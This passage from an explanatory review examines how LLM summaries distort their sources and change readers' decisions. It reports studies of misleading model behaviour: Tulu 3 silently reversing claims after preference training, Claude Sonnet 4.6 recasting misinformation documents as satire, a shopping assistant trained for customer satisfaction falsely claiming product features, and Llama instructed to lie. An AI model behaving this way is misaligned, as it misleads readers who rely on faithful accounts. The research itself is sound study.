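| Summarizing news at about half length (Park and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summaries that stated a reported claim as fact | 45%, with wide disagreement between judges |
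| Editing a document 20 times (Laban and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4 | Loss of similarity to the original | 19–29% |

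## Do the distortions change what people decide?

Many changes in wording don't affect any decision. For example, the change of tense in the coffee summary probably wouldn't alter a doctor's advice. Researchers can find out which distortions matter by showing one reader the source and another the summary, then comparing their decisions. A *decision flip* occurs when the two readers decide differently.

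In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured decision flips in financial analysis, using LLMs as the readers. They took 300 quarterly filings (only the section in which management discusses the results) and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors. The documents came from the large American companies in the S&P 100 index and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. For the main results, GPT-5.4 mini condensed each document into 20 bullet points, which kept about 4% of the text.

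### How to measure a flip

Another LLM, the *decision model*, read the full document and estimated what it implied for the company's stock over the next quarter. It gave three probabilities that add up to 1: bearish (a loss of more than 5%), bullish (a gain of more than 5%) and neutral (anything in between). The researchers ran this three times and averaged the answers, then did the same with the summary. They instructed the model to use only the text provided. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each served as the decision model, and the main figures are averages over both.

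The label with the highest average probability counts as the decision. The *decision flip rate* is the share of documents for which the summary leads to a different decision from the source. Suppose four filings lead to the decisions bullish, neutral, bearish and neutral, and their summaries lead to bullish, bullish, bearish and neutral. Only the second decision changes, so the rate is 25%.

A summary can also weaken a decision without reversing it. *Total variation distance* measures how far the probabilities move, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). If $p_s$ stands for the probabilities after reading the source and $p_c$ for those after reading the summary, then

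$$d(p_c,p_s)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}|p_c(v)-p_s(v)|,$$

where $v$ runs over bearish, neutral and bullish. Suppose the source gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 in that order, and the summary gives 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. The distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.05+0.25+0.30)=0.30.$$

The decision is still bullish, but with much less confidence. A small shift can also flip the decision, as when the probabilities move from 0.10, 0.46 and 0.44 to 0.10, 0.44 and 0.46, a distance of only 0.02.

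An LLM's decisions also vary between readings of the same text, so some would change even without a summary. To measure this variation, Lee and colleagues had the decision models reread the full source.

| What the decision model read | Filings: flip rate | Filings: average distance | Earnings calls: flip rate | Earnings calls: average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
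| A plain summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 0.121 | 21.7% | 0.114 |
| A summary from a contextual prompt | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| The better of two contextual summaries, after an audit | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |

Plain summaries flipped more than four times as many decisions as rereading did. All four summarizing models the team compared flipped at least twice as many as rereading. Software that shortens a text by deleting its least informative words flipped even more, between 41 and 60% of decisions.

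The flips also depended on which model wrote the summary. Some models pushed decisions toward bearish and others toward bullish, and any two of them led to different decisions on about one document in four, so an investor who switched summarizing tools could reach different conclusions from the same filings. In a smaller check with 150 documents, lengthening summaries from 20 to 40 bullet points brought the probabilities closer to those from the source, but the flip rate stayed well above the rate for rereading.

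### Missing context

Lee and colleagues traced part of the problem to summaries that keep the headline results but leave out the context readers need to interpret them. They had an LLM split each document into single facts and label each one as headline, context or boilerplate. A rise in revenue would be a headline fact, and that the rise came from a one-time sale would be context. In the filings, context made up 25% of the facts in the source but only 9% of those in the summary. Summaries of the earnings calls, which are shorter than the filings, kept most of the context.

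The team then added some of the omitted facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. Restoring context brought back the source's decision for 37% of the flipped filings, compared with 16 to 19% when the team added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts. The gap was narrower for earnings calls, at 33% against 19 to 27%.

The comparison's design somewhat favors context, because the labeling instructions defined context as facts whose removal would change how the decision model interpreted a headline. Most flipped filings also did not return to the source's decision when their context was restored. Some of those flips may come from the choice of headlines, and others from documents so evenly balanced that almost any change would alter the decision.

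### A better prompt and an audit

With the contextual prompt, the model is still limited to 20 bullet points, but it is told to give each number with the context that makes it meaningful, such as last year's figure, the company's own forecast or an offsetting cost, and to include caveats only where they change the interpretation. The flip rate for filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. The improvement for earnings calls was small enough to be due to chance.

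Some of the gain may be specific to this experiment. The plain prompt told the model to put exactly one fact in each bullet point, so a figure and its caveat took up two of the 20 bullet points. An ordinary request for a summary has no such rule, so it might do less damage. The contextual prompt also told the model that its reader would make a bearish, neutral or bullish judgment, and that the summary should lead to the same judgment as the source. If Sparck Jones is right that a summary's content should depend above all on its purpose, we would expect that information alone to improve the summary.

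The audit starts with two contextual summaries, one from GPT-5.4 mini and one from DeepSeek V4 Flash. An LLM agent looks for points where they disagree, searches the source for the relevant terms and reads the surrounding passages. After at least four such checks, it picks the summary that overstates less or, if they tie, the one that covers more. The agent may not edit the summary it picks, because in early trials editing tended to remove the context that the summary had preserved.

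On one earnings call, for example, executives of the defense company Lockheed Martin said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, was too unsettled to quantify. They also warned that they could not guarantee an end to problems with older programs. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The agent chose the other summary, which kept both qualifications. Gemini's decision was neutral when based on either the source or the chosen summary, but bullish when based on the rejected one.

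The audit had the lowest average flip rates, but its advantage over the contextual prompt alone was not statistically significant. Even with the audit, summaries flipped about three times as many decisions as rereading did.

A flip may not be a mistake, since the source may have supported the worse investment. Lee and colleagues tested this in a commercial forecasting product by measuring how well its forecasts ranked stocks by actual returns. Forecasts based on plain summaries did worse than those based on the full documents. Forecasts that used the audit did 8.3% better than the full-document forecasts and 23.8% better than the plain-summary forecasts. In normal operation, the product uses the full document when it can't resolve a discrepancy, so the gain may not come from the summaries alone.

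These flip rates may not carry over to people. The decision models had to ignore everything outside the text, while an analyst who knows the company might notice that a caveat is missing. The summaries also kept only 4% of a document, far less than the half-length news summaries that Park and colleagues studied. The results apply most directly to automated systems in which one model acts on another model's summary.

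### Shoppers and people searching the web

Experiments show that people follow a summary's tone, though the effects vary widely. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label product reviews and news interviews, and LLM summaries of them, as positive, neutral or negative. On average, the summary's label differed from the source's in 26% of cases.

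In one example, a customer praised a tablet's apps, speed and looks at length before returning it for lack of storage. GPT-3.5 Turbo cut the praise to half a sentence and listed the complaints, and the label changed from neutral to negative. The customer had made all of those complaints, so this was an emphasis shift.

The team then asked 70 people whether they would buy various products. Some read the original reviews, which were neutral or negative, and others read summaries that had wrongly turned them positive. Those who read the summaries chose to buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

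UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes the result as customers being "32% more likely" to buy. That figure is a difference in percentage points and comes from deliberately extreme examples. According to an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), only about 4% of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. More summaries, 6 to 21% depending on the model, turned a positive review neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. Typical summaries must therefore have a much smaller effect on sales, possibly in the opposite direction.

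One of the paper's peer reviewers objected that it did not compare LLMs with human summarizers, who also change the tone of what they summarize. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not tell whether LLMs are worse. The missing comparison matters for judging the models, but it matters less to the buyer, who is misled in either case.

When people read both the summary and the source, the order matters. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale three times: after reading its description, after reading either an AI summary of the reviews or a few actual reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers had rewritten each of Amazon's summaries by hand into a positive and a negative version covering the same features.

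When people read the summary before the reviews, it moved their attitudes about 0.9 points toward its view, compared with about 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had a similar effect whichever came first. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. Reading the source can thus undo much of a misleading summary's effect, but someone who decides from the summary alone doesn't get that correction. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

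The effects are smaller when the summary is one item among many. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results about debated health topics, some with an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms. The attitudes of people who saw a summary moved toward its stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with those who saw none, a small effect. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. People who generally trusted AI more tended to move further. The experiment varied the summaries' stance and did not test their faithfulness, but it suggests that a one-sided selection of true points can shift opinion slightly.

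### Professionals

Experiments with professionals are few and small. The most relevant is *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), which asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients. For some patients the physicians had only the hospital record, and for others they also had an LLM summary with references to the original notes. When they had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Their accuracy was 88.0% on those questions and 86.4% when they worked from the record alone.

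This is a useful contrast to the financial results, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers had built the summaries around a checklist of what matters in heart failure, so the model had guidance on what its readers would need. The physicians answered questions about facts in the patient's history and did not have to choose a treatment. They could also decide when to trust the summary, and they seem to have been selective. They relied on it alone for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures but only 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid a common class of heart drugs.

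Summaries can also influence what professionals and investors pay attention to. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports a field experiment in which investors received an AI summary of a company's annual report during a virtual conference call. Investors asked 46% more questions on these calls than on calls without a summary, and the questions kept closer to the summary's topics. More of the questions came from less experienced investors. The summaries seem to have helped people take part, but they may also have made the topics they left out less likely to come up.

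### Do readers notice, or check the source?

Readers can check the source if they suspect a problem, but the faults in a fluent summary rarely make them suspicious. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had 69 people with a background in machine learning judge abstracts of research papers. Each paper had its original abstract, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full paper. About half of the participants had to guess which kind they were reading, and they did no better than chance. Of 33 abstracts the model had written in full, they identified three and thought 20 were written entirely by humans.

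The researchers conclude that disclosing who wrote an abstract increases trust, even for abstracts written entirely by the model. Their figures support this better for the human and edited abstracts. On a scale from −2 to 2, average trust rose with disclosure from 0.38 to 0.78 for the human abstracts and from 0.28 to 0.83 for the edited ones, but only from 0.51 to 0.54 for the model's own.

None of the ratings measured faithfulness, since participants did not compare the abstracts with the papers. Several participants did complain that an abstract contained no numbers. Readers can notice when something they expect is missing, such as results in an abstract, but they have no obvious sign that a caveat specific to one study has been left out. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who used AI summaries of patient records reported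 missing or confusing information more often than fabrications. They may have noticed what was missing because they knew what such a record should contain, but their reports can't include omissions that nobody noticed.

Professionals say they check AI outputs often, though not always. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The 56 who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly said they checked an average of 70% of its outputs line by line. Almost two-thirds had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less, but it is unclear which causes which, because people who rarely check also see fewer reasons for distrust. The survey relied on memory and covered drafting as well as summaries, so staff may check summaries more or less often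 than they reported.

The public may check less. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary in their search results are less likely to click the links below it.

The kind of help readers get also affects whether they catch errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of checking an AI system's answers about a document. Some people had only the document, some also saw relevant passages from it, and others got an LLM's explanation that recommended whether to accept the answer. Those with the explanation accepted more answers and missed more errors. Those with the passages accepted fewer answers and tended to reject even correct answers that combined several parts of the document.

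## Why do models distort their sources, and do they know it?

A model can drop a "might" from its source because its output must be short, because its training text rarely hedges, because people rewarded it for sounding sure, or because it learned something that conflicts with the source. Several of these causes can affect the same sentence, and experiments have isolated only some of them.

### Short summaries lose context first

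Length limits make models drop context before headline facts, as the shrinking share of context in Lee and colleagues' financial summaries showed. A model that has to pick 20 facts will probably rank a rise in revenue above the remark that a one-time sale caused it, because the remark looks minor on its own.

Some studies nevertheless find that shorter texts are more faithful. According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a length limit cut the rate of unfaithful content from 9.0% to 5.6% for Llama-70B but raised it from 15.7% to 18.2% for Jais-70B. Part of the improvement comes from shorter summaries containing fewer claims that could be wrong. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested this with 50 questions about supplied passages. A model answered each question three times, once in one short sentence, once with no set length, and once in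 detail. The short answers got better faithfulness scores than the detailed ones, but the order reversed once the researchers controlled for length.

Because such scores ignore omissions, a tight limit can improve a model's score while removing the caveat that the decision maker needed.

### Training text makes broad claims look normal

Before a model summarizes a paper, it has learned from its training text how people write about research. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, from May 2026, examined whether papers are more confident in some sections than in others. It used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly each of about 14,000 papers from eight journals stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion.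 In the other two, which cover the humanities and the social sciences, the three sections were about equally confident.

This matters because many papers are behind paywalls while their abstracts are free, so a model may have trained on far more abstracts than discussions. It would then have learned a more confident version of the same findings. The study did not examine any model's training data, though, and its ratings come from one model and cover papers from one publisher. The ratings also count against Grawitch's objection that abstracts are unusually cautious. In most fields, abstracts were rated as more confident than discussions about the main result, though discussions may still contain bolder speculation about other matters.

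A second study looked at how models respond to *generics*, which are present-tense claims about a whole category without a quantifier, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 18 research conclusions as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge. They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees to rate, on five-point scales, how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did the same task 50 times each. The table shows how far the average ratings of generics differed from laypeople's.

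| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts in the relevant fields were more skeptical than laypeople, and the models were less skeptical than either group. Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Among people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that" and only 6% preferred the generic claim without a qualifier. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic claim 52% of the time, and one of its explanations was that hedging "can dilute the message".

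These ratings could help explain why generics are so common in LLM summaries, but DeepSeek's results complicate that explanation. It rated generics as applying more widely than any other group did, yet it chose the bare generic in only two of 50 runs. A model can apparently interpret generics broadly without often writing them. Some of the high ratings may also be reasonable, because DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings, and a claim supported by many studies deserves more credence than the sentence alone would suggest.

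A model with no preference for bold claims may still choose the wrong words for a degree of doubt. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine LLMs sets of predicted probabilities, for example of a flood or a cancer, and had them choose from seven phrases between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". The models also rated the uncertainty of the prediction on a similar scale. They usually gave the same answer to the same numbers, but the order of their phrases often didn't match the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Supplying the exact statistics did not solve the problem, so the difficulty seems to be in turning a quantity into words. Most of the models were small, but one was GPT-5.4. A summarizer can avoid the problem by copying the source's hedge instead of rewording it.

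### Raters reward confidence, but not always

After an LLM has learned to predict text, companies train it further on people's preferences. Raters compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the LLM learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Any weakness in the raters' judgment can carry over to the LLM.

One such weakness is trust in a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that paid online raters overlooked more factual errors and inconsistencies in assertive answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in five reward models. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, though a sensible reward model would do the reverse. When the hedge was on the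 correct answer, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

The hedges in this experiment expressed the answerer's own doubt, whereas a "may" in a medical abstract expresses the researchers' doubt. A model could in principle learn to drop the first kind of hedge and keep the second, so the experiment shows a pressure toward confident wording but not how much that pressure affects summaries.

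Training can also push models to weaken claims. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used set of answers about images that GPT-4V had rated, and found that preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as rejected answers of similar length. A model trained on such ratings would presumably learn to hedge more. This might be one reason GPT-5.4 weakened more research findings than it strengthened when it rewrote them as news, but that is a guess.

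### When the source conflicts with what the model learned

A model also brings facts from its training to every source it reads, but it usually follows the source when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave five models a single text that contradicted something they had learned, without prompting them to recall what they had learned, and four of the five followed the text in 94 to 100% of cases. The paper points to two possible mechanisms when models fail to follow a text. The parts of the network that copy material from the input may fail to retain it, or the parts that store learned facts may overwrite it.

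Failures are much more common when the source makes a claim that models have strong reasons to reject. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the models accept and the other made the opposite claim. Some of the false claims concerned health, science or social groups, and others were factual or mathematical errors. A further set covered moral, political and unsettled scientific questions. The models had to summarize each document, and an LLM judge counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The main measure was

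$$\text{FaithGap}=\text{FaithRate}(\text{accepted claims})-\text{FaithRate}(\text{opposing claims}).$$

The gap is zero if a model reports both kinds of document equally well. When asked for a plain summary, every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for the smallest version of Llama 3.1 and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. On the moral, political and unsettled questions, where models have no firm view, every model was faithful at least 86.6% of the time.

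Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but this overstates how misleading it was. When asked to summarize false claims about health, science and social groups, it refused in 46.6% of cases, which a reader can hardly miss, and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3, a family of open models, reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases without saying so, which would have led readers to believe that the document argued the opposite of what it did.

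Tulu 3's developers released versions from several stages of training, so the stages can be compared. After the 70-billion-parameter model had learned to imitate example answers, it was faithful to 90.9% of these documents and reversed 6.2%. After further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it was faithful to 36.3%. Zahraei and colleagues describe this stage as training away the hedges that would have made the change visible, but their figures support a narrower claim, that silent reversals increased much more than hedging, which rose slightly from 2.3% to 4.9%.

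They propose that the preference data treated faithful summaries of harmful claims as bad answers. But Tulu 3's reward model still scored the faithful summary higher in 78.6% of pairs on these sensitive topics, where a reward for faithfulness was most needed, compared with 97.4% on moral, political and unsettled questions. Removing safety examples from the training data raised faithfulness on the sensitive topics by 7.5 percentage points, but the gap across all documents fell only from 21.8 to 20.2.

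Reversals almost disappeared with real documents. When seven models summarized 328 posts containing health misinformation, between 37 and 46% of each model's plain summaries were unfaithful. These usually softened the post's claim, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". The softening matters to an analyst who needs to know how strongly a group asserts a falsehood, and much less to someone who wants medical advice. It also shows why models both overstate and understate certainty. A preference for confident prose strengthens claims in general, while knowledge that conflicts with the source weakens claims the model has learned to reject.

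### Where the words are in the document

Models often favor the beginning or end of a long input over the middle. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested this in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, using 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Five models summarized the debates, and another model tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone. The closer the reconstruction was to the original speech, the better the summary had represented the speaker.

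The two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, favored those at the end and left out many in the middle. Speaking order affected GPT-5 the least. Telling a model to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference, but the bias shrank when the model summarized each speech separately before combining the results. This suggests that the bias came from summarizing the whole debate at once, rather than from the content of the middle speeches.

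The strength of the effect varies. In the reviews and interviews that Alessa and colleagues studied, summaries were only slightly more similar to the beginning of the source than to the rest, with average similarities of 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and 0.82 to 0.84 for the middle and end. Some of that difference may reflect good summarizing, since writers often put their main point first. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research in which the favored position varies with the model, the task and the length of the input.

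*SCOUT* (2026) notes that leading models find a single planted fact in a very long text almost perfectly, so the cause can't be that models are unable to read the middle of a document. It also notes that they are weaker at combining scattered evidence and at working out what a text only implies. A summary has to combine scattered evidence whenever a result is on page 3 and its main limitation is on page 80.

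### Less training data for some languages

Models see far more text in English than in most other languages. In the debates, the summaries represented speeches less well when the speaker's language had fewer Wikipedia articles, a rough measure of the available training text. Cunningham and colleagues were surprised to find that this was also true when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Some of the loss may have happened in those translations, which often went through a third language. The tool that measured similarity may also have worked less well for rarer languages. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models themselves, and speaking order had a larger effect.

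The red-teaming study has the same problem of interpretation. ALLaM, a model specialized in Arabic, had an unfaithfulness rate of only 1.2% without a length limit, and *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* attributes this to its specialization. But Jais-70B, the worst model in the comparison, also focuses mainly on Arabic. More training text in a language probably helps, but it clearly isn't enough.

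### What would it mean for a model to know?

Whether a person knowingly misstates something depends on what they believe, and it is hard to establish what an LLM believes about the world, or whether "belief" is the right word. The question is easier for summaries and translations because the source is part of the model's input. If the output leaves out a "might" or "the ministry denies this" that was in the source, we know the model had access to those words.

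Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, build a definition on this kind of access. They define a *knowing falsehood* as a statement that a model asserts while believing it to be false. If $C$ is everything in the conversation before the response, then the response contains a knowing falsehood when it asserts at least one statement $s$ for which

$$\mathrm{Bel}_M(\neg s \mid C),$$

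meaning that the model $M$, given $C$, believes that $s$ is false. One way to establish the belief is to find clear evidence for it in $C$. The statement is then a *contextual falsehood*, and anyone can identify it from the transcript alone. If the belief has to be established in some other way, such as by questioning the model without the pressure to lie, Hollinsworth and colleagues call the statement an *introspective falsehood*.

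In the embassy report, two officials said that the ministry might postpone the vote if talks fail, and the ministry denied it. The summary "According to the ministry, it might postpone the vote" contradicts the report, so it is a contextual falsehood. "The ministry will postpone the vote" is a less clear case, because a vote that might be postponed may well be, and the report doesn't establish otherwise. The sentence contradicts the report only if we read it as "the report states that the ministry will postpone the vote". That reading seems natural for a summary, but the definition doesn't require it. A summary that leaves out the denial contains no false statement, so it falls outside the definition. The definition also excludes misleading true statements, and intent is not part of it.

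A strict reading would therefore miss most of the faults found in practice. In the browser summaries of news articles, far more sentences added something unverifiable than contradicted the article. But a contextual falsehood can be true, as in the odorless water example, because the concept concerns whether a statement is faithful to its source, not whether it is true.

The definition also assumes the belief instead of measuring it. It treats clear evidence in the input as enough to show that the model holds the belief. That is a practical rule for labeling examples, but a model can have a sentence in its input and not use it. The parliamentary speakers missing from the summaries, for example, were in the input.

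An experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating whether a model has information from whether it uses it. A shopping assistant based on the small model Llama-3-8B received information about products and answered customers who wanted a particular feature. When the information showed that a product lacked the feature, the assistant still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, and in 67.9% afterwards. When the information did not cover the feature, the share of positive claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

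Liang and colleagues also asked the model separately, in multiple-choice form, what was true. Its answers had not become less accurate along with its sales claims, so the researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. The false claims about missing features fit the definition of a contextual falsehood well. But a salesperson has a reason to mislead that a summarizer usually lacks, and the researchers had deliberately trained the model for customer satisfaction.

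### Asking the model afterwards

A simple test is to show a model its own summary next to the source and ask it to find errors. If it finds a dropped hedge, it can tell "might" from "will" in that passage, so it can't have dropped the hedge because it was unable to understand it. A fair test would also include faithful summaries, to see how often the model reports errors that aren't there.

The audit by Lee and colleagues resembles this test, though its agent compared summaries by two different models. Having the agent check the source before choosing between them reduced decision flips by 2.0 percentage points for filings and 3.7 points for earnings calls, compared with choosing at random. The improvement was small, but it shows that a model could detect some of the distortions when it checked for them.

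A model checking its own summary can also miss an error for the same reason it made the error. For example, a model that softened a claim because it had learned the claim was false might then approve the softened version. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies a related problem in LLM judges whose own beliefs conflict with the reference answer they are supposed to use.

If a model finds a distortion when asked to check its work, that is little evidence that it knew about the distortion while writing. The check is a new run of the model, with the finished sentence in its input and an instruction to compare it with the source. The model had neither when it chose the word "will". Similarly, a writer who finds a typo while proofreading did not type it knowingly. A failed check is no better as evidence that the model didn't know, because information that influenced the writing may not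 influence the later answer.

### Looking inside the model

*Activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, are produced while it writes. If they differed reliably between faithful and unfaithful sentences, the model would have some information about the difference at that point.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found such a difference when they told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about simple facts, such as the capital of Australia. Before the model began its answer, possible false answers such as "Sydney" appeared in its intermediate computations at formatting markers. These markers played no such role when it answered truthfully. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words, reduced false answers to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes.

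So a lie on request and an ordinary mistake can come from different processes in the same model. But the experiment did not include summaries, and nobody tells a summarizer to drop a hedge. If researchers applied the same method to summaries and found the pattern seen in instructed lies, that would be a strong hint that the dropped hedge was more than an ordinary mistake. Not finding the pattern would leave open the possibility that the model had registered the hedge in some other way.

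Zahraei and colleagues studied summaries by Gemma 3 27B. They compared the model's activations for documents it had learned to accept with those for opposing versions, and found that most of the difference lay along a single direction. Removing the component along that direction corrected 11 of the 12 unfaithful summaries in a set of 30. The activations therefore reflected something about the conflict between the source and the model's training, and this helped cause the distortion. But the researchers compared two kinds of source, not faithful and unfaithful sentences, so the result doesn't show that the model represented its own summary as wrong. The test also covered outright falsehoods, which are much more conspicuous than the omission of a qualifier such as "in this sample".

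### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentions a caveat that the summary omits, the model did not simply overlook the caveat. This evidence has an advantage over a later check because the reasoning is part of the input from which the model writes the summary.

Zahraei and colleagues had models reason before summarizing, then classified the reasoning. In 65.1% of its cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued in its reasoning that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it as written. The summary often falsely presented the document as satire or a thought experiment. This is the most direct sign in these studies that a model identified what a source claimed and then departed from it. When GPT-4o failed, its reasoning typically discussed structure and style and never mentioned whether the claim was true, so someone reading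 it would have had no warning.

Reasoning does not reliably make summaries more faithful, either. It widened the gap for Llama 3.1 70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points, but with the real health posts, the share of unfaithful summaries fell from 37–46% to 17–42%. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), reasoning models covered more of a conversation in fewer words, but the reasoning version of one large Qwen model was slightly less faithful than the plain version (93.9% against 95.3%).

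The written reasoning may also leave out what drove the answer, so the conflict could have influenced GPT-4o even though its reasoning doesn't mention truth. And these studies concern claims that a model rejects, while most lost hedges come from sources that it has no reason to dispute. For those sources, reasoning that notes "the trial lasted only 26 weeks" followed by a summary that calls the drug safe would suggest that the model knew it was distorting the source. Even then, the model might have dropped the detail to save space, as a human editor might, so the reasoning would also have to show that it recognized how much the detail mattered to the reader.

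## Should an unfaithful rendering count as a failure of honesty?

If a model's reasoning showed that it noticed a caveat, recognized how much it mattered to the reader, and left it out anyway, it would be hard to call the summary honest. Most renderings come with no such record, so whether to call an unfaithful one dishonest depends on what someone vouches for by passing on another person's words, and on whether a false impression can be dishonest if nobody meant to create it.

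### What a translator or summarizer asserts

A translator vouches for what the source says, not for whether it is true. If an official tells the embassy that the ministry might postpone the vote, a translator who puts this into English claims only that the official said it. A translator can therefore translate a lie without lying. For the same reason, a translator who silently corrected an official's wrong date would mislead the reader about what the official said, even though the new date was right.

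In the essay "Footing" (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three meanings of "speaker": the *animator*, who voices the words, the *author*, who chooses them, and the *principal*, whose position they express and who has to answer for it. When a president reads out a speechwriter's text, the president is the animator and the principal, and the speechwriter is the author. In the embassy report, the two officials are the principals of the claim that the vote might slip. The translator chooses the English words and so is their author, but the officials remain the principals. A translator who writes "will" for "might" therefore commits the officials to something they never said.

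Translators make one claim of their own, though they rarely state it, which is that the English matches the original. A summarizer makes the same kind of claim about each point in the summary, and a looser one about the selection. People who ask for a summary accept that it will leave things out, so the summarizer doesn't claim to be complete. But someone who reads "According to two officials, the ministry might postpone the vote if the talks fail" will assume that nothing else in the report overturns this account. If the summary omits the ministry's denial, that assumption is wrong even though every word of the summary is accurate.

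Under the code of ethics of the American National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, court interpreters should preserve everything in the original message, including hedges and false starts. They should not guess when they have failed to hear or understand something, and they should correct their own errors on the record. An interpreter who drops a "maybe" out of tiredness has breached the code's duty of accuracy, even without intending to mislead. The rules on guessing and correcting are closer to honesty, because an interpreter who notices the lost "maybe" and keeps quiet has done something worse than make a mistake.

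### From lying to innocent error

The same faulty summary can have very different causes. On most accounts, *lying* means stating something one believes to be false, usually in order to deceive. A human summarizer who has read the ministry's denial and writes "the ministry has not commented" is lying.

Leaving out the denial to make the story more exciting is misleading, but it is not lying in this sense, because no sentence is false. The philosopher Jennifer Saul argued in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is not generally morally better than lying. In one of her examples, a cook wants to kill a guest who has a severe peanut allergy, and prepares the meal with peanut oil. When the guest asks about peanuts, the cook truthfully replies that there are none in the meal, which endangers the guest as much as a lie would.

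Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (2005) describes a third attitude, that of the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues' study of the shopping assistant, takes its title from this idea. In a rendering, the indifference that matters is to the source. A summarizer who skims the heading and writes down what embassy reports usually contain is indifferent in this way, though the summary may get several points right by luck.

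A *negligent* summarizer wants to get it right but doesn't take the care the task requires, for instance by stopping at the semicolon before the denial. A summarizer makes an *innocent error* if its copy of the report lacked the last line and nothing suggested that anything was missing.

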